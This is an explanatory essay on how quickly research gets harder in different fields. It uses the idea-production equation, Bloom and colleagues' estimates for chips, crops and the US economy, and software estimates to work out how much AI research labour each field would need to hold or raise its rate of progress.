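# How differences in research returns between fields change the AI research labor each field needs

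## The question and the equation behind it

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. The pace hardly changed, but the research needed to sustain it grew. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of some forty chipmakers and equipment manufacturers and concluded that each doubling had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure they repeat in the journal version (2020). They found a similar pattern, at different speeds, in most of the crops and diseases they examined and in the US economy as a whole.

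Those extra researchers were people, but AI systems may supply some of the next ones. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, lists AI augmenting or replacing human researchers among the forces that could raise growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading AI company's computing hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems reach expert level in AI research at roughly today's running costs.

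Whether millions of AI researchers is a lot depends on how quickly research gets harder in a given field. A modest addition of labor could produce a lot of progress where research gets harder slowly, but a field where it gets harder quickly could add a great many researchers and barely speed up. The question is therefore how many AI researchers each field would need, and what they would be needed to achieve.

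### The equation, one symbol at a time

Economists usually approach the question through an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

g = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

**A** is the technology level a field has reached. It can be transistors per chip, bushels of wheat per acre or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined).

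**g** is the progress rate, the yearly proportional growth of A. A hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers and a technology level that is 1 today and improves by 2% a year, so its g is 2%.

Measuring progress in percentages is a choice that can change the conclusion, and the equation's answers are useful only to someone who cares about percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises A by a constant percentage. They call this a convenient definition and concede that their real question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Counting the transistors added each year would lead to the opposite conclusion about chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes that number about three million times larger, while research effort grew by a factor of 18, so transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of more than 100,000.

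**I** is research input, the effort that goes into the field. The exponent **λ** (lambda) is the percentage by which the progress rate rises when research input rises by 1% at one moment. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. If λ is 1, doubling the invented field's 1,000 researchers lifts progress from 2% to 4% a year. If λ is 0.75, doubling them lifts it only to about 3.4%, because some of the newcomers repeat work others are already doing or wait for results they need before they can start.

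Nobody has settled the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and 0.75 in an appendix. They also suggest that λ depends on how fast research grows, because doubling it within a single year would cause more duplication than doubling it over decades. This probably matters more for AI than for their historical data, since AI labor could arrive much faster than universities have ever trained scientists.

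**β** (beta) describes how strongly research gets harder as A rises. Suppose the invented field reaches a technology level of 1.1 and still has 1,000 researchers. Its progress rate drops from 2% to about 1.8% if β is 1, or to 1.5% if β is 3. The researchers are as able and work as hard as before, but they have already made the easier improvements.

**θ** (theta) is a constant that makes the units agree. In the invented field, with λ equal to 1, it is 0.00002, which means that each researcher adds 0.002 percentage points to the yearly progress rate. Its value rarely matters, because it cancels when one compares a later date with today:

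g later ÷ g today = M^λ × (A later ÷ A today)^(−β)

Here **M** is the input multiple, the research input the field needs at the later date divided by the input it has today. This version of the equation is the useful one for planning because it can be used without knowing θ and gives the same answer whether one counts wheat in bushels or tonnes.

*Research productivity* is the progress rate divided by research input. In the invented field, it is 0.002 percentage points per researcher today. If β is 3, it falls to 0.0015 once the technology level has risen by a tenth.

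The yearly fall in research productivity depends on a field's rate of progress, g, as well as on β. When λ is 1, the fall is roughly β multiplied by g. A field with a β of 1 therefore loses about 2% of its research productivity a year if it progresses at 2% a year, and about 10% if it progresses at 10%. A steep yearly fall can mean that research gets harder quickly with each step, or only that the field is progressing quickly. Bloom and colleagues found that fast progress explained the steep fall in chips.

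The *returns to research*, **r**, equal λ divided by β. In steady growth, when A and I both grow at constant rates, r is also the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. If λ is 0.75 and β is 3, r is 0.25, so research input has to grow by 4% for every 1% of growth in the technology level. The *required input growth*, **h**, is the yearly growth in research input that keeps the progress rate constant, and it equals g divided by r. For the invented field, h would be 8% a year.

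The equation treats λ and β as fixed, but they may change over time. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity, measured in years of life saved per publication or clinical trial, rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then declined. A single β fitted to this record averages over a period when research was getting easier and one when it was getting harder. The equation seems to summarize long, smooth histories reasonably well, but it seems less reliable for a field that is young or has just acquired a new method.

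### How economists came to assume that research gets harder

The first growth models built on ideas, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. In the notation above, β is 0 and λ is 1, so research never gets harder and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth forever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, and modified Romer's model to fit. Jones (1998), in the later review *Growth*, explains that Romer's assumption implies accelerating growth in a country with a growing population, but growth did not keep accelerating in the twentieth century. Once β exceeds 0, long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, while the size of the workforce affects only how rich the country is at a given date. Other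 economists defended constant research productivity by supposing that a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. To test this, Bloom and colleagues examined individual crops and chips, and found that research productivity was falling sharply in nearly every case there too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the same equation in their models of AI progress.

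### Counting researchers, human and artificial

The "18 times as many researchers" in chips is based on research spending, not headcount. Bloom and colleagues divide a field's research spending by the average income of college-educated men in the United States, and call the result the effective number of researchers. A field that spends $100 million in a year when that income is $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if only 600 people work there and the rest of the money buys microscopes and materials.

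Research effort is measured as spending divided by a wage because spending covers equipment as well as people. Spending also weights people by their pay, so if a field hires its best candidates first, the weaker ones it hires later count for less. Spending is divided by a wage, and not only by a price index, because wages rise with technology. Otherwise, research productivity would appear to fall even in a model like Romer's, where it is constant by assumption, because each researcher would achieve as much as before but cost more.

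The measure has weaknesses. Bloom and colleagues point out that as more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented, which would distort the wage series. They got similar results when they repeated their calculations with GDP per person instead of the wage. Erdil and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that when a field is already large, part of any extra spending goes to higher pay for the same scarce researchers. Doubling the spending then produces less than double the research, and an average wage may not fully correct for this.

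AI labor needs a unit that can be added to human research labor. An *AI researcher-equivalent* is the AI work that adds as much to a field's research input as one average human researcher working for the same period. Because the unit measures contribution, it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of copies of a program. One copy that works fast and around the clock might amount to several equivalents, and ten copies that need constant correction might amount to less than one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI labor similarly, adding it to human labor in the equation's research-input term. The unit is based on an average researcher, whereas Chan and colleagues count their millions in top researchers. It also sets no limit on cost, while Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost.

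Because effective researchers include equipment, adding AI labor to them is less simple than it looks. An AI system that reads papers and designs experiments can replace the salaries in a research budget more easily than the greenhouse. The *elasticity of substitution*, **σ** (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and beyond some point more thinking without more experiments achieves very little.

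Most fields also differ from AI research in where the new labor comes from. In AI research, a higher technology level means better automated researchers, who then raise it further, and the studies by Chan and by Cunningham are mainly about whether that loop accelerates. Most other fields have no such loop. Better wheat, for example, does not produce more wheat breeders. Chips are a partial exception because, as Chan and colleagues observe, better chips run better chip-design software. In the remaining fields, AI labor comes from outside, so one can work out how much a field needs without first forecasting how AI will improve.

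### Three targets that sound alike

How much AI labor a field needs depends on the goal set for it, and most of the confusion about this comes from the word "doubling".

*Holding the progress rate* means keeping the invented field improving at 2% a year, which doubles its technology level in about 35 years. The chip industry held its rate of progress, but needed 18 times the research effort to do so. Holding the rate takes a growing workforce whenever β is above 0. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that, in the kind of model Jones introduced, a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. A single large addition of AI labor therefore raises the rate only temporarily. Because the workforce must keep growing, the number of AI researchers the field needs can only be given for a specific date.

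*Doubling the progress rate* means raising it from 2% to 4% a year, so that the technology level doubles in about 17 years. The field needs more research input immediately to reach 4%, and its input must then grow faster than before because the field is moving into harder problems twice as quickly. Doubling the rate for one year therefore takes far less research input than doubling it for thirty. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of progress in a decade, which is the same type of target with a factor of ten instead of two.

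A field can double its technology level without adding researchers if it has enough time. Suppose the invented field keeps a constant 1,000 researchers, with λ at 1. If β is 1, its technology level rises in a straight line and doubles after 50 years. If β is 3, doubling takes about 117 years. Adding researchers shortens that time, and the number needed depends on the deadline.

Moore's law shows how the technology level can be confused with the progress rate. When chip density doubles every two years, the technology level doubles, but the progress rate stays constant at about 35% a year with continuous compounding. If the progress rate doubled, density would double every year.

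### The order of work

Getting from an economist's estimate to a number of AI researchers takes five steps.

1. Choose an estimate of how quickly research gets harder in the field. It may come as a yearly fall in research productivity or as a β, and it should rest on measures of A and I that belong together.
2. Compute the input multiple M for one target and one date. The required research input is then M times today's.
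3. Convert the multiple into AI labor. This means subtracting what human researchers will supply, expressing the remainder in AI researcher-equivalents, and allowing for equipment and experiments that AI labor cannot replace.
4. Attach a range. Neither β nor λ is known precisely, and an error in the required input growth compounds with every year that the target runs.
5. Compare the requirement with supply, meaning the AI labor that the available computing hardware could run and the share of it that this field could expect to get.

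## Choosing field estimates and putting them on one scale

The summary table in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues has estimates for computer chips, four crops, new drugs, three disease categories, publicly traded firms and the US economy. The first four columns below are theirs. The implied progress rate g is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by β, and the returns to research r are 1 divided by β.

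| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity (also h) | β as published | Implied g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 35% | 5 |
| Corn, version 1 | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Corn, version 2 | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 1.4% | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, version 1 | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | 1.2% | 0.16 |
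| Soybeans, version 2 | 1969–2009 | 4.4% | 3.8 | 1.2% | 0.26 |
| Cotton, version 1 | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.40 |
| Cotton, version 2 | 1969–2009 | −1.3% (a rise) | −0.9 | 1.4% | – |
| Wheat, version 1 | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.9% | 0.15 |
| Wheat, version 2 | 1969–2009 | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.9% | 0.27 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – | – | – |
| All cancers, publications | 1975–2006 | 0.6% | – | – | – |
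| All cancers, trials | 1975–2006 | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Breast cancer, publications | 1975–2006 | 6.1% | – | – | – |
| Breast cancer, trials | 1975–2006 | 10.1% | – | – | – |
| Heart disease, publications | 1968–2011 | 3.7% | – | – | – |
| Heart disease, trials | 1968–2011 | 7.2% | – | – | – |
| Firms, sales | 3 decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Firms, market value | 3 decades | 9.2% | 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 |
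| Firms, employment | 3 decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | 4.5% | 1.1 | 4% | 0.9 |

The third column also gives the required input growth, h, because research input has to grow as fast as research productivity falls to keep growth constant. The US economy therefore has to double its research effort about every 13 years. The doubling time is 10 years for chips, 7 for corn version 1, and 21 for wheat version 2. Cotton version 2 is the only row where research productivity rose, so its research input could in principle have shrunk by 1.3% a year without slowing the growth of yields.

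The calculations below use four of these rows as reference cases: wheat version 2 (3.3%), the US economy (5.3%), Moore's law (6.8%) and corn version 1 (9.9%).

The figures are less exact than they look, though the discrepancies are small next to the gaps between fields. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the economy's decline as 5.1% a year. A 41-fold fall works out to 5.1% a year over 73 years and 5.3% over 70, so the discrepancy may only reflect how one dates the decades. Two disease rows also differ from the paper's detailed results, which give 5.1% for cancer trials and 6.8% for breast cancer publications. Erdil and colleagues quote a β of about 3.1 for the economy from the 2020 journal version.

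### What the chip and crop figures count

For chips, output is the number of transistors on a processor. Bloom and colleagues assumed this number grew at a steady 35% a year, so any uncertainty in their chip estimate comes from the measure of research input.

Deciding which research spending to count is hard, because a company like Intel does much besides packing transistors more tightly. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the share of a firm's patents in the semiconductor class as a guide. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Weighting every firm's spending by its patent share gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity, or 4.8% a year, compared with 18-fold in the baseline. A broader count includes everything that specialist chipmakers spend, but halves the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips. It gives a 26-fold fall, or 7.6% a year. The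 8-fold and 26-fold falls correspond to β values of 0.14 and 0.22.

Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, or 13.6% a year. This is probably an artifact of the starting date, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and its spending grew from almost nothing. Erdil and colleagues warn that this can make narrow measures of input grow far faster than broad ones in a young field. An estimate for a new field based on the budgets of its two or three leading companies could easily overstate h.

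For crops, output is the average yield per planted acre on American farms. Because yields vary with the weather, Bloom and colleagues smoothed the series and used its growth over the following five years. Input is the number of effective researchers, based on public and private research spending. Version 1 counts only research on seeds, through cross-breeding and genetic modification, including work on traits such as insect resistance. Version 2 adds research on protecting the crop, such as new herbicides and pesticides. Neither version counts research on machinery, farm management or what happens after the harvest.

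Switching between versions changes h by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Version 2 seems to match the output better, since a farmer's yield depends on pesticides as well as seed. The reference cases for wheat and corn use different versions, so part of the gap between 3.3% and 9.9% comes from differences in what each version counts. Under version 2, h for corn is 6.2%.

The crop figures also combine growth in research with changes in the speed of progress. On version 1, corn research grew 23-fold while research productivity fell 52-fold, so yield growth ended the period at less than half its starting rate. Yield growth roughly halved in wheat, rose by about a quarter in soybeans, and nearly tripled in cotton, which is why cotton looks so favorable.

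The reference figures are averages for their periods, so a field that has since slowed needs less input growth to hold its current rate of progress. Corn's 9.9%, for example, corresponds to average yield growth of 1.4% a year. If yield growth fell steadily over the period, it ended near 0.9%, and holding it there with a β of 7.2 would take input growth of roughly 6% a year.

### Whether the output is the right one

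Agriculture is an attractive case because the product has barely changed. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, points out that an ear of corn today is more or less the same as one from fifty years ago, unlike a phone. But the result still depends on how output is measured. In Iowa, yield per acre more than doubled between 1963 and 2020 while yield per plant stayed about the same, because farmers now fit more than twice as many plants on an acre. An economist who used bushels per plant as A would find almost no progress.

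Crop research also has aims other than yield. A pest-resistant variety can save a farmer money on pesticide without producing more grain, and drought tolerance raises yields only in dry years. If a growing share of research went to such aims, research on yield grew more slowly than crop research as a whole. What's New Under the Sun argues that this is unlikely to explain the whole decline in research productivity, because the share of corn research devoted to yield would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. A smaller shift is plausible. If the share halved between 1969 and 2009, h for corn version 1 drops from 9.9% to about 8.2%.

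For the US economy, output is total factor productivity, which economists infer from the growth that labor and capital don't explain. It therefore depends on choices such as how much growth they credit to education. Input is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

The rows for firms measure technology less directly. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for innovation, and left out decades in which a firm shrank. As What's New Under the Sun notes, a firm can grow by entering a new market without inventing anything. These rows help check whether chips and crops are outliers, but they seem a poor basis for estimating how much research labor a technology needs.

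The table also includes only fields that had usable data. Bloom and colleagues considered many others, including the price of light. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues reproduce, they explain that they dropped it because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and they did not know how to build a research series that captured all the relevant work. Fields that rely heavily on research from neighboring fields are therefore probably underrepresented, and nobody knows whether their h would be higher or lower.

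### Why drugs and diseases have no β

β applies to percentage growth, and medical progress, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, does not come in percentages. For drugs, they count the new active substances that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, a number that has shown little trend. For diseases, they estimate the years of life saved per 1,000 people. They multiply the disease's share of all deaths by the years a person loses by dying of it, and then by the percentage fall in its death rate.

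They used absolute gains because US life expectancy at birth has risen in nearly a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. But a β computed from absolute gains would have a unit, so it would change if someone measured life expectancy in months instead of years.

The rates of decline still give an h, but for a different target. The 3.5% for new drugs is the input growth needed to keep the number of approvals per year constant. A constant number of approvals is a shrinking percentage of all the drugs approved so far, so this target is less demanding than keeping wheat yields growing at a constant percentage rate, even though wheat's figure of 3.3% is almost the same.

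The disease rows also depend heavily on whether research input is measured by publications or clinical trials. For all cancers, h is 0.6% with publications and 5.7% with trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year by 2006.

### How β comes out of a rate of decline

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so research productivity falls at the rate β × g. They can therefore estimate β by dividing the rate of that fall by g, the rate of progress. For chips, research productivity falls about 7% a year and progress is 35% a year, which gives a β of 0.2. For the economy, the rates are about 5% and about 1.5%, which gives a β of a little more than 3.

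If λ is really below 1, the same division gives something else. Research productivity is then θ × I^(λ−1) × A^(−β). It falls at the rate

β × g + (1 − λ) × (growth rate of I)

The second term is the effect of crowding among researchers. In steady growth, I grows at (β/λ) × g. Putting this into the expression gives

β × g + (1 − λ) × (β/λ) × g = (β/λ) × g

In steady growth, dividing h by g gives β/λ, so the figure Bloom and colleagues publish as β is an estimate of β/λ. Multiplying that figure by g gives h without further correction for λ.

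A planner can easily correct for λ twice by accident. Suppose they take the published β of 0.2 for chips, decide that λ is really 0.75, and compute h as (0.2 ÷ 0.75) × 35%. The result is about 9% a year instead of 6.8%, because the 0.2 already includes crowding. Over 30 years, the error roughly doubles the input multiple, from about 8 to about 15. To use a λ of 0.75, the planner also has to lower β to about 0.15, which returns h to its original value.

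We can check this against the appendix in which Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75. Their rate of decline for chips drops from 6.8% to 5.1% there, and dividing 5.1% by 0.75 gives 6.8% again. The match is only approximate in the other three reference cases because progress was not perfectly steady. Dividing by 0.75 gives 3.9% for wheat instead of 3.3%, 5.5% for the economy instead of 5.3%, and 10.5% for corn instead of 9.9%.

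Using the ratio is also more realistic. Erdil and colleagues show that when A and I both grow at constant rates, the data are enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not either value separately.

Their simplest estimate of r, which they call the naive method, divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of I. From 1948 to 2014, US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27 and β/λ about 3.7, reasonably close to the published 3.1. For wheat version 2, research grew by 1.7% a year and yields by 0.9%, so the naive β/λ is 1.9, about half the published 3.7. The wheat estimates differ because Bloom and colleagues treat the slowdown in yields as a sign that research got harder, while the naive method does not account for it. When λ is 1 and the equation holds, the naive method is correct only if progress was steady, while Bloom and colleagues'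 approach is correct either way.

### Why β cannot be compared between fields

β depends on the unit used to measure A, so ranking fields by β can mislead. Bloom and colleagues rank fields this way when they conclude that returns diminish much less in chips than in the economy as a whole.

Suppose one economist measures a field's technology level as A and another measures it as B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. For chips of a fixed size, A could be the total number of transistors and B the number along one edge, which makes k equal to ½. Because B is a power of A, it grows at k × g. Using the equation for g and then replacing A with B^(1/k) gives

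growth rate of B = k × θ × I^λ × A^(−β) = k × θ × I^λ × B^(−β/k)

The second economist finds a progress rate of k × g and a β of β/k. Multiplying them gives

(β/k) × (k × g) = β × g

The k cancels and λ is the same for both economists, so h = (β/λ) × g is also the same. But the returns to research change from r to k × r.

Measured along the edge, chips improve by 17.5% a year and have a β of about 0.4, although the chips and the research behind them are the same as before. With k at about 0.027, chips would have corn's β of 7.2 and would improve by just under 1% a year. A β of 0.2 for transistors and 3.4 for productivity therefore means only that a 1% step takes less research in the first unit than in the second. The equation gives no reason to count a doubling of transistors and a doubling of national productivity as equal amounts of progress.

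Comparing fields by h avoids the problem and ranks them differently than β does. Wheat version 2 has a slightly higher β than the US economy (3.7 against 3.4), but it needs input growth of only 3.3% a year, compared with 5.3% for the US economy. Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, yet only corn has a higher h among the four reference cases.

The proof covers only changes of unit that replace A with a power of A. Replacing a quantity with its logarithm, for example, changes the equation. This matters for chess ratings, which have no natural zero, so a rise from 3,000 to 3,300 points is not a 10% improvement. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a form of A in which exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential progress.

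### Converting other published figures

Economists publish the same information in several forms. The table converts the usual ones to h.

| Published figure | Required input growth, h | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of research productivity, in years | 69% ÷ half-life | US economy: 69% ÷ 13 = 5.3% |
| β estimated with λ set to 1 | β × g | Chips: 0.2 × 35% = 7% |
| Separate estimates of β and λ | (β ÷ λ) × g | Chess engines: (0.476 ÷ 0.392) × 55% = 67% |
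| Returns to research, r | g ÷ r | Chess engines: 55% ÷ 0.825 = 67% |
| Elasticity of absolute improvements to A | (1 − elasticity) ÷ λ × g | Chips, with λ at 1: (1 − 0.8) × 35% = 7% |

The last row is for papers, such as the one by Cunningham and colleagues, that describe how the absolute yearly improvement responds to A. The elasticity in these papers equals 1 − β.

All growth rates have to use continuous compounding. A quantity that doubles every T years grows at 69% ÷ T per year, and one that multiplies by x each year grows at the natural logarithm of x. The choice of convention hardly matters for crops but does for AI, because a quantity that triples every year grows at 110% with continuous compounding and at 200% in everyday usage.

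### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rating into efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needs to play equally well, with about 99 rating points counting as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests developers run each day on the project's shared testing platform.

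Erdil and colleagues' fitted estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive method gives 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by only 23%. At an r of 2.4, testing has to keep growing by 23% a year to sustain efficiency growth of 55%. At 0.825, testing has to grow by 67% a year, and growth of 23% would in the long run sustain progress of only about 19% a year. Erdil and colleagues treat the fitted value as the better one, which seems right given that it uses 255 observations. Extrapolating the average pace is risky with either value, because part of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when developers added a neural network.

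The researchers had much less data for four other software fields. For each field, they combined a single figure for improvement over the whole period and a count of the authors who published on the topic with deliberately vague prior assumptions. The r for these four fields is the ratio of the central estimates of λ and β. The intervals for chess extend about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

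| Software field | Period | g | β (interval) | λ (interval) | r | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2013–2024 | 55% | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.39 (0.24–0.55) | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 67% |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 92% | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 1.4 | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 76% | 1.02 (0.21–3.91) | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.4 | 52% |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 35% | 0.65 (0.14–2.89) | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 3.3 | 10% |
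| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11% | 1.29 (0.25–4.95) | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.0 | 11% |

The intervals for β in the last four rows span a factor of about 20, so h in those rows is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The row for logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, is even less reliable. Erdil and colleagues took its rate of progress from another paper's claim that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and then assumed that hardware doubled every two years. The 35% is therefore the rate of hardware growth under Moore's law, not a measured rate of progress in solvers.

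### AI research itself

For AI research, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available estimates in September 2026. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated slower growth, by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the yearly factor was 3.5, and Ho estimated in 2026 that it was 10.

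On the input side, the research organization Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew by 2 to 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 3.3 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold while input doubled, r would be 3.3, and if efficiency grew by half while input tripled, r would be 0.37.

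This ninefold spread matters much less for the input needed to hold the pace than for whether AI progress can accelerate by itself, which depends directly on r. When r is the growth of A divided by the growth of I, g ÷ r equals the past growth of I, so the disputed figure for algorithmic efficiency cancels. Holding the recent pace therefore takes a doubling or tripling of research input every year (an h of 69% to 110%), whether algorithms improved threefold or tenfold.

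Even the figure for input is uncertain, because staff numbers include people who do no research and leave out AI systems that do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research input, input may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, and a calculation that assumes steady growth no longer fits well.

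### Fields without a published estimate

For older industries, recent work still relies on Bloom and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, cite them for evidence on agriculture and semiconductors. In the Bloom working paper, the crop series end in 2009 and the chip series in 2014.

What's New Under the Sun describes evidence from other countries but gives no values of β. Boeing and Hünermund found that research productivity fell about as fast in German firms as in American firms, and much faster in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that it rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others from 1996 to 2015. In German information services, productivity growth per researcher was higher in the second half of that period than in the first.

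For a field that none of these studies cover, the shortcut from the AI calculation can be used. If progress has been steady for a couple of decades, the past growth rate of research input is an estimate of h that doesn't require β or λ. If progress has slowed, this estimate is too low. For example, wheat research on version 2 grew by only 1.7% a year while yield growth halved, and keeping the original pace would have required research to grow by about 3.3% a year.

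## Holding a field's progress rate

A field holds its progress rate when research input grows just fast enough to make up for the research getting harder. To find that growth rate, take the equation g = θ × I^λ × A^(−β) and ask how fast its right-hand side changes. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. Since θ is constant, the progress rate itself grows at

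λ × (growth rate of I) − β × (growth rate of A)

The growth rate of A is g. For g to stay where it is, the whole expression has to equal zero, which gives

growth rate of I = (β/λ) × g = h

Because g stays constant, h does too, and research input grows exponentially. After T years the input multiple is

M = e^(h × T)

and research input doubles every 0.69 ÷ h years. With an h of 8% a year, the invented field's 1,000 researchers have to become about 2,200 after ten years and 5,000 after twenty.

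| Reference case | h | M after 10 years | M after 20 years | M after 30 years | Average input over first 10 years | Progress rate after 10 years if input stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 3.3% | 1.39 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.18 | 75% of today's |
| US economy | 5.3% | 1.70 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.32 | 65% |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 1.97 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 1.43 | 60% |
| Corn, version 1 | 9.9% | 2.69 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 1.71 | 50% |

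To maintain its rate of progress, wheat needs 39% more research input by the tenth year, and corn needs 169% more. Because the increase is gradual, corn uses only 71% more researcher-years over the whole decade than a constant workforce would. The gap between the two crops widens after that, and wheat takes thirty years to reach 2.69 times today's research input, which corn reaches in ten.

The last column shows what happens to the progress rate if research input stays flat. If λ is 1, the rate after T years is today's rate divided by 1 + h × T. The rate in corn halves within a decade but doesn't fall to zero. Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They suggest that slower growth in research input may have contributed to the global slowdown in productivity in the fifteen years before 2017.

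### Why a 36-fold spread in β almost disappears

β is 7.2 for corn and 0.2 for chips, a 36-fold difference. Yet after ten years, corn's input multiple is only 1.4 times that of chips, and after thirty years 2.5 times. The formula multiplies β by g, and chips have been improving 25 times as fast as corn, which cancels most of the difference.

In steady growth, g equals the growth rate of research input multiplied by λ/β. If two fields expand their research equally fast, the one with the lower β progresses faster, but (β/λ) × g is the same in both. Differences in h can therefore come only from how quickly each field expanded its research and from changes in its rate of progress. The growth rates of research budgets vary much less than β does, because few industries can expand their research by 10% a year for several decades.

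Chips have a high h despite their low β because the industry expanded its research quickly. Bloom and colleagues think it did so because many other industries use chips. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to make ever more research worthwhile, even as each researcher achieved a smaller percentage gain.

The next table compares h with the past growth rate of research input. The two are equal where progress was steady. The last column divides past input growth by β, with λ set to 1, to give the progress rate a field could sustain in the long run if its research input kept growing at the past rate.

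| Reference case | Past growth of research input | h | Average past progress rate | Progress rate the past expansion can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| US economy | 4.3% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 6.8% | 35% | 35% |
| Corn, version 1 | 7.8% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

To hold the pace of progress in chips, the industry would have to keep expanding research at exactly the rate it did for four decades, because Bloom and colleagues assumed steady progress of 35% a year. In the other three cases progress slowed, so repeating the past expansion would not restore the period's average pace. Drug companies expanded their research by 6.0% a year, more than the 3.5% needed to keep the number of new drug approvals constant, and approvals rose.

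Most of h is normal growth that human researchers were already supplying in these fields. AI labor has to supply only the part that people no longer will, which could be most of h if research workforces stop growing.

### AI software

Favorable returns do not help much if a field is progressing very quickly. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts r at 1 for AI algorithms, compared with 0.29 for the US economy and 0.14 for corn. To hold a constant pace, research input must double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, but grow 147-fold each time corn yields double. However, corn yields take fifty years to double at 1.4% a year, while algorithmic efficiency that triples every year doubles in less than eight months. At that rate, AI research input has to double about sixteen times in a decade.

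Holding the recent pace means that staff at leading AI companies keep doubling or tripling every year. After ten years, M is 2^10, or about 1,000, if staff double each year, and 3^10, or about 59,000, if they triple. A company with 1,000 researchers today would then need the equivalent of 1 million to 59 million.

Software for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling, shows that the high M comes from the fast rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues roughly estimate that this software also has an r of about 1. But it improved by 11% a year rather than 110%, and holding that pace for a decade takes an M of only about 3.

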